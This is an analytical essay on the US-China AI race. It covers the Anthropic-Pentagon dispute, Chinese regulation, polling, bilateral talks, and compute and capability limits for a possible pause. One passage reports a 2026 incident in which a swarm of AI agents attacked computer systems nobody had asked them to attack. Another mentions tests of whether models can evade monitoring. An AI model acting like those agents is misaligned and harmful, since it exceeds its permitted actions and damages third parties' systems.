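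The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms". The story brings them support from Washington and perhaps from other governments that don't want to be left behind. This explains why companies repeat it, but it could still be true. Transformer's position is also complicated, because its main funder has supported research groups whose former staff helped design Biden's chip controls. The article discloses this and criticises both that circle and Trump's.

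### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, described a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development".

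Geopolitics is a poor explanation for why Google dropped its pledge in 2025, since China had published its plan to lead the world in AI a year before Google made the pledge. By 2025, however, Google's American competitors had become willing to take defence business that Google was turning down. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and later partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic had begun supplying its own models to those agencies through Palantir.

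Google's immediate gain from dropping its pledge was modest. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about what Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend on data centres and equipment in a day. In December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a service for its whole workforce. Google already sold cloud computing to the military, and a supplier that refuses some kinds of work is less likely to win the larger contracts that follow. Commerce therefore explains the decision better than geopolitics or ethics. Google's executives may sincerely believe that democracies should lead, but they could have believed this in 2018, when Google made the pledge, so the belief is a weaker explanation for dropping it.

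### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) called the military's adoption of AI "a race" and told its branches to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense One (2026) reported that, in the same strategy, the department required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use" and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI. Anthropic's contract didn't meet that standard because it excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

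Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", he wrote, but current AI wasn't reliable enough to control them, and Anthropic had offered to help improve it.

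The Pentagon replied that laws and military policies already covered these concerns (Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). It also feared that Anthropic might shut off its models during an operation. Anthropic says it can't control a model once the military has installed it on a classified network (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said publicly that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

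Blanche's objection is also ethical. Voters in a democracy can remove a president but not the head of a software company, which is a good reason not to let companies decide how the military fights. The reply is that a supplier may decline to sell something, and that elected officials also have to respect citizens' rights. Both sides appealed to democracy but disagreed about whether its main protection should be elected control of the military or limits on what the government can do to its citizens.

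According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, "even if unrelated to the military". The Pentagon could instead have ended the contract and hired another company. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its limits. Amodei observed that the two threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

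Two courts have since disagreed about the government's reasons. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and called the record behind the decision "slim" (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under another law, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026). At the hearing in May, however, one of the judges had seen no "evidence of maliciousness".

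On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

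Rivalry with China explains why the Pentagon wanted advanced AI with no conditions attached. But the government also tried to cut one of the country's leading laboratories off from every defence contractor, a step that would weaken the American side of any race. A wish to control suppliers, and to discourage others from setting conditions, explains that step better than rivalry does. OpenAI and xAI did agree to supply the Pentagon on its terms. Commercial interest is enough to explain their decision, though they may also have thought that such choices belong to the government.

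Commercial interest is a weaker explanation of Anthropic's refusal. The company risked its $200 million contract (Gioino, 2026, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand*), and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The refusal may have won some goodwill among customers and staff, but the company could hardly have expected that to outweigh the losses. Ethics and worries about reliability probably explain the refusal best.

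Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two uses of AI, but both wanted the United States to win the race. In the statement that announced the refusal, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it found a replacement, and said that the company and the Pentagon had much more in common than they had differences.

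### China by the same standard

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in several ways. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. Many services offered to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

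The government says these rules protect the public and national security. Labels do help people recognise fakes, and a non-binding national safety framework covers the loss of human control. But the rules on political content mainly protect the Communist Party, so they are stronger evidence of its wish to stay in power than of its concern for safety. China also requires approval before release and still has laboratories a few months behind the frontier, which is evidence against the claim that any restraint would mean losing the lead.

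China's use of AI for surveillance is the strongest reason to think that a Chinese lead would be morally worse than an American one. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app that police used in Xinjiang, a region where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. Companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers.

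The United States also has surveillance powers, as the dispute over purchased data shows. But Anthropic was able to refuse its government publicly, sue it and win in one court. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory doing the same. This is a moral difference between the two systems, and it would shrink if the American government could punish any supplier that set limits on the use of its products.

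Xi presents China's offers of global governance as ways to share the benefits of AI, though they would also bring China customers and influence. His complaint about overstretching national security is hard to reconcile with his own government's use of it to make Meta give up Manus. At a UN meeting in 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under that position, China gives up little and can continue its military research. Some of the offers could still help poorer countries, just as an American chip or a free Chinese model can be useful whatever its provider's motives.

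### What the public wants

American polls show large majorities favouring safety over speed in AI development, but the questions differ, and so do the interests of the organisations that asked them. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Axios published its results with the polling company Harris. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules.

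| Poll | What it asked people to choose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies building AI slowly and getting it right first time, or building it quickly and making some mistakes | 77% for slowly, 23% for quickly |
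| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans for the careful approach |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Several policies on AI that exceeds human ability | 64% against developing it until it is proven safe, or ever; 5% for fast development with little regulation |

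Gallup's result is the most useful of these because its question gives a drawback on each side and Gallup's partner had no obvious interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute's question is the only one in the table that mentions being first, but it also presents caution as a defence against foreign enemies, so someone worried about China could choose the careful approach for that reason.

In the Gallup survey, about four in five Americans also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many must want both safety rules and a lead. Most of the public apparently either doesn't believe that restraint would lose the United States its lead or hasn't had to think about it. None of the questions in the table presented the choice that the race argument assumes, in which China moves ahead if the United States keeps its rules.

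## What the two governments have agreed, and what limits agreement

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit any model, chip or training run. Their most specific published promise concerns nuclear weapons and dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima.

The two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government published the promise in its own account of the meeting. The promise changed little for Washington, because American policy had required a human "in the loop" for such decisions since 2022. It doesn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response, and a leader with only minutes to decide could depend heavily on both. Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so neither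 can check that the other complies.

### Talks since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a way to manage security risks.

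More than two years then passed without official AI talks, Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks in 2024. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, discussed AI with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these discussions as part of trade consultations. Bessent's department also helped direct the November rule on renting chips abroad, so it is negotiating over AI risks while restricting AI chips. Brookings lists chip controls, open models and China's access to American models among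 the issues the two sides need to address.

### The September 2026 texts

Each government published its own version of what the two had agreed on AI at the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
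| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the term in the Chinese text is still "AI". Although the difference is trivial, it is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have accepted.

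Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither of these passages defines an incident.

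A channel between the two governments could be useful if an AI system did damage that looked like a deliberate attack. In an incident at OpenAI in 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If such agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington hadn't ordered it. The channel would help only if American officials admitted the mistake and Chinese officials believed them.

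A crisis line would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump had ruled out more ambitious terms beforehand. He wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to The New Indian Express's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi called for AI to stay under human control but did not propose limiting AI.

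### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. There are three public accounts of what they agreed:

- **Trump** said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.
- **China's government** said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
- **Bessent** said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found this in no written statement released after the talks.

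Bessent's version would go well beyond the 2024 promise, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, which would rule out many of the autonomous weapons both militaries are developing, or only that a person switches the machine on, which would rule out almost nothing. Without a text, nobody can tell which meaning the leaders intended, or whether they agreed on either.

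There appears to be no public record that the exchange promised for November took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, but he didn't mention a session. Officials may have met quietly, or may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced a "next round" in November, and both governments had publicised the September talks, so it would be odd for them to hold a round without mentioning it.

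### What a stronger agreement would need

An agreement that restrained either country would need a defined limit, a way to verify compliance and a response to cheating. Most proposals start with a limit on compute, because a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and it is easier to count chips than to track ideas.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how inspectors could check such a limit:

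1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly gather a large number.
2. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including its data and settings.
4. Inspectors take snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that they match the declared runs.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a country secretly used 32,000 of its million registered chips for one banned run, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one that took part.

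The method fails for chips nobody has registered. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about twenty times the number in this example. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a government that wanted to cheat could collect some of them. Inspectors would first have to find them or persuade Beijing to declare them.

If one side cheats, the other's simplest response is to resume development. The threat of this deters cheating only if the other side would detect a breach before falling too far behind. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, so discovering a breach after six months could be too late.

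Washington could also offer China chips in return for compliance and cut off the supply after a breach. It would have to relax its export controls first, because it can't threaten to cut off chips it already withholds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". That would limit China's computing power, but negotiators couldn't offer chips as an incentive.

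### Why a compute limit may not hold

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence that limits on compute would be harder to set than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, finds that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

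California's AI safety reporting law, SB 53, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty with the same threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed does about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would keep about 32,000 of them busy for three months. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a secret project could train an equally capable model with far fewer chips:

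| When the project starts | H100s needed for three months | Chance that 100 random checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 96% |
| In one year | 5,400 | 42% |
| In two years | 900 | 9% |

Repeating the checks every week for three months would raise the last figure to about 69%, but only for registered chips. By then the project would need only slightly more than 760 H100s, the threshold for the US rule on remote access. The limit would therefore have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller groups of chips.

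backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The LessWrong post gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing those advances could help a secret project. One reply argues that a pause under Plan A would have to be shorter than its designers expected.

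Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, is less pessimistic. Kaplan's figure covers most but not all of the 2026 Claude models, and Nesov suspects that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, used more. If dangerous capabilities appear only at that level, a limit could still catch them for a while. The table also assumes that a secret project has access to every new technique, although laboratories keep many of them private.

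Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. This suggests that a cap on a lab's total computing power would work better than a cap on each training run, because it would also slow the experiments that let later runs use less compute. But it would be harder to negotiate, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers.

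The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, takes the strictest approach. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and restrict research into better training methods. The research restrictions address Kaplan's point directly, but they are the hardest part to enforce because inspectors can't observe a researcher thinking of a better algorithm the way they can count chips.

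### Limiting capability instead

An agreement could limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

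Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might make models less safe.

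Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests publishing how well people oversee AI agents and how a laboratory divides its computing power. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they would require inspectors to work inside the laboratory.

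Even a friendly inspection is difficult. When the evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The same concern would apply to a Chinese inspector, who would work for a rival.

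METR could still publish its main conclusions. Inspectors trusted by both countries might similarly report only whether a laboratory had crossed a limit. But Beijing has no obvious reason to trust an American evaluator, and nobody has yet set up a joint one.

### Proposals for a halt

Campaigners and politicians have proposed several kinds of halt, while some company leaders prefer a slowdown.

| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | Whom it would bind |
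|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for six months | All laboratories, voluntarily at first |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Everyone |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors", with a pause on advanced AI | Those subject to American law |
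| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | The rate of progress, without stopping it | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then China if possible |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with the "precursor" traits it lists, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the act would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Trump could veto either bill even if the new Democratic majorities passed it.

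The main objection is that a pause by one side would give the other the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's September 2025 roadmap to superintelligence, backed by over $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to a law that bound only American companies, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that both countries kept.

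Amodei makes a similar objection, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could achieve this without America losing its lead. America would keep its lead during such a slowdown only if China slowed down too or the chip controls held China back.

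### When restraint would serve both sides

In models of the race, a joint pause can benefit both states if each is worried enough about losing control of AI, compared with what it would gain by winning, and confident enough that the other has stopped. It must also be hard for either state to win by cheating before the other reacts, and the extra time must make AI safer.

| Condition | What outsiders can observe today | Whether it holds |
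|---|---|---|
| Both leaderships fear a loss of control enough | Public statements, but not private beliefs | Doubtful in Washington, unclear in Beijing |
| Each can check that the other has stopped | Large buildings and power supplies, but not what the chips are doing | No |
| A cheat can't win before the other side reacts | The gap between released models | Unknown, because secret models don't count |
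| The extra time makes AI safer | Published safety research and some outside assessments | Partly |

On the first condition, each side has dismissed warnings about AI as a ploy to help the other. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their tone, and the November article in the party journal *Qiushi* shows that some senior people in Beijing take the danger seriously. But neither government has published an estimate of the risk, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

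Governments could change the second condition soonest. They could define an incident, say who answers the channel and test it without revealing much about their models. That would show whether each side keeps a small promise, but not whether either had stopped training. Declaring large data centres would help more, but it would expose China's smuggled chips and give each military a list of targets.

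Nesov notes that Anthropic has delayed a large training run until January 2027, which is a small test of whether restraint gives away the lead. If Chinese laboratories don't gain on Anthropic in the meantime, a short delay probably sacrifices less of the lead than opponents of a pause fear. The result would be weaker evidence about a national pause, because OpenAI and Google can continue while Anthropic waits.
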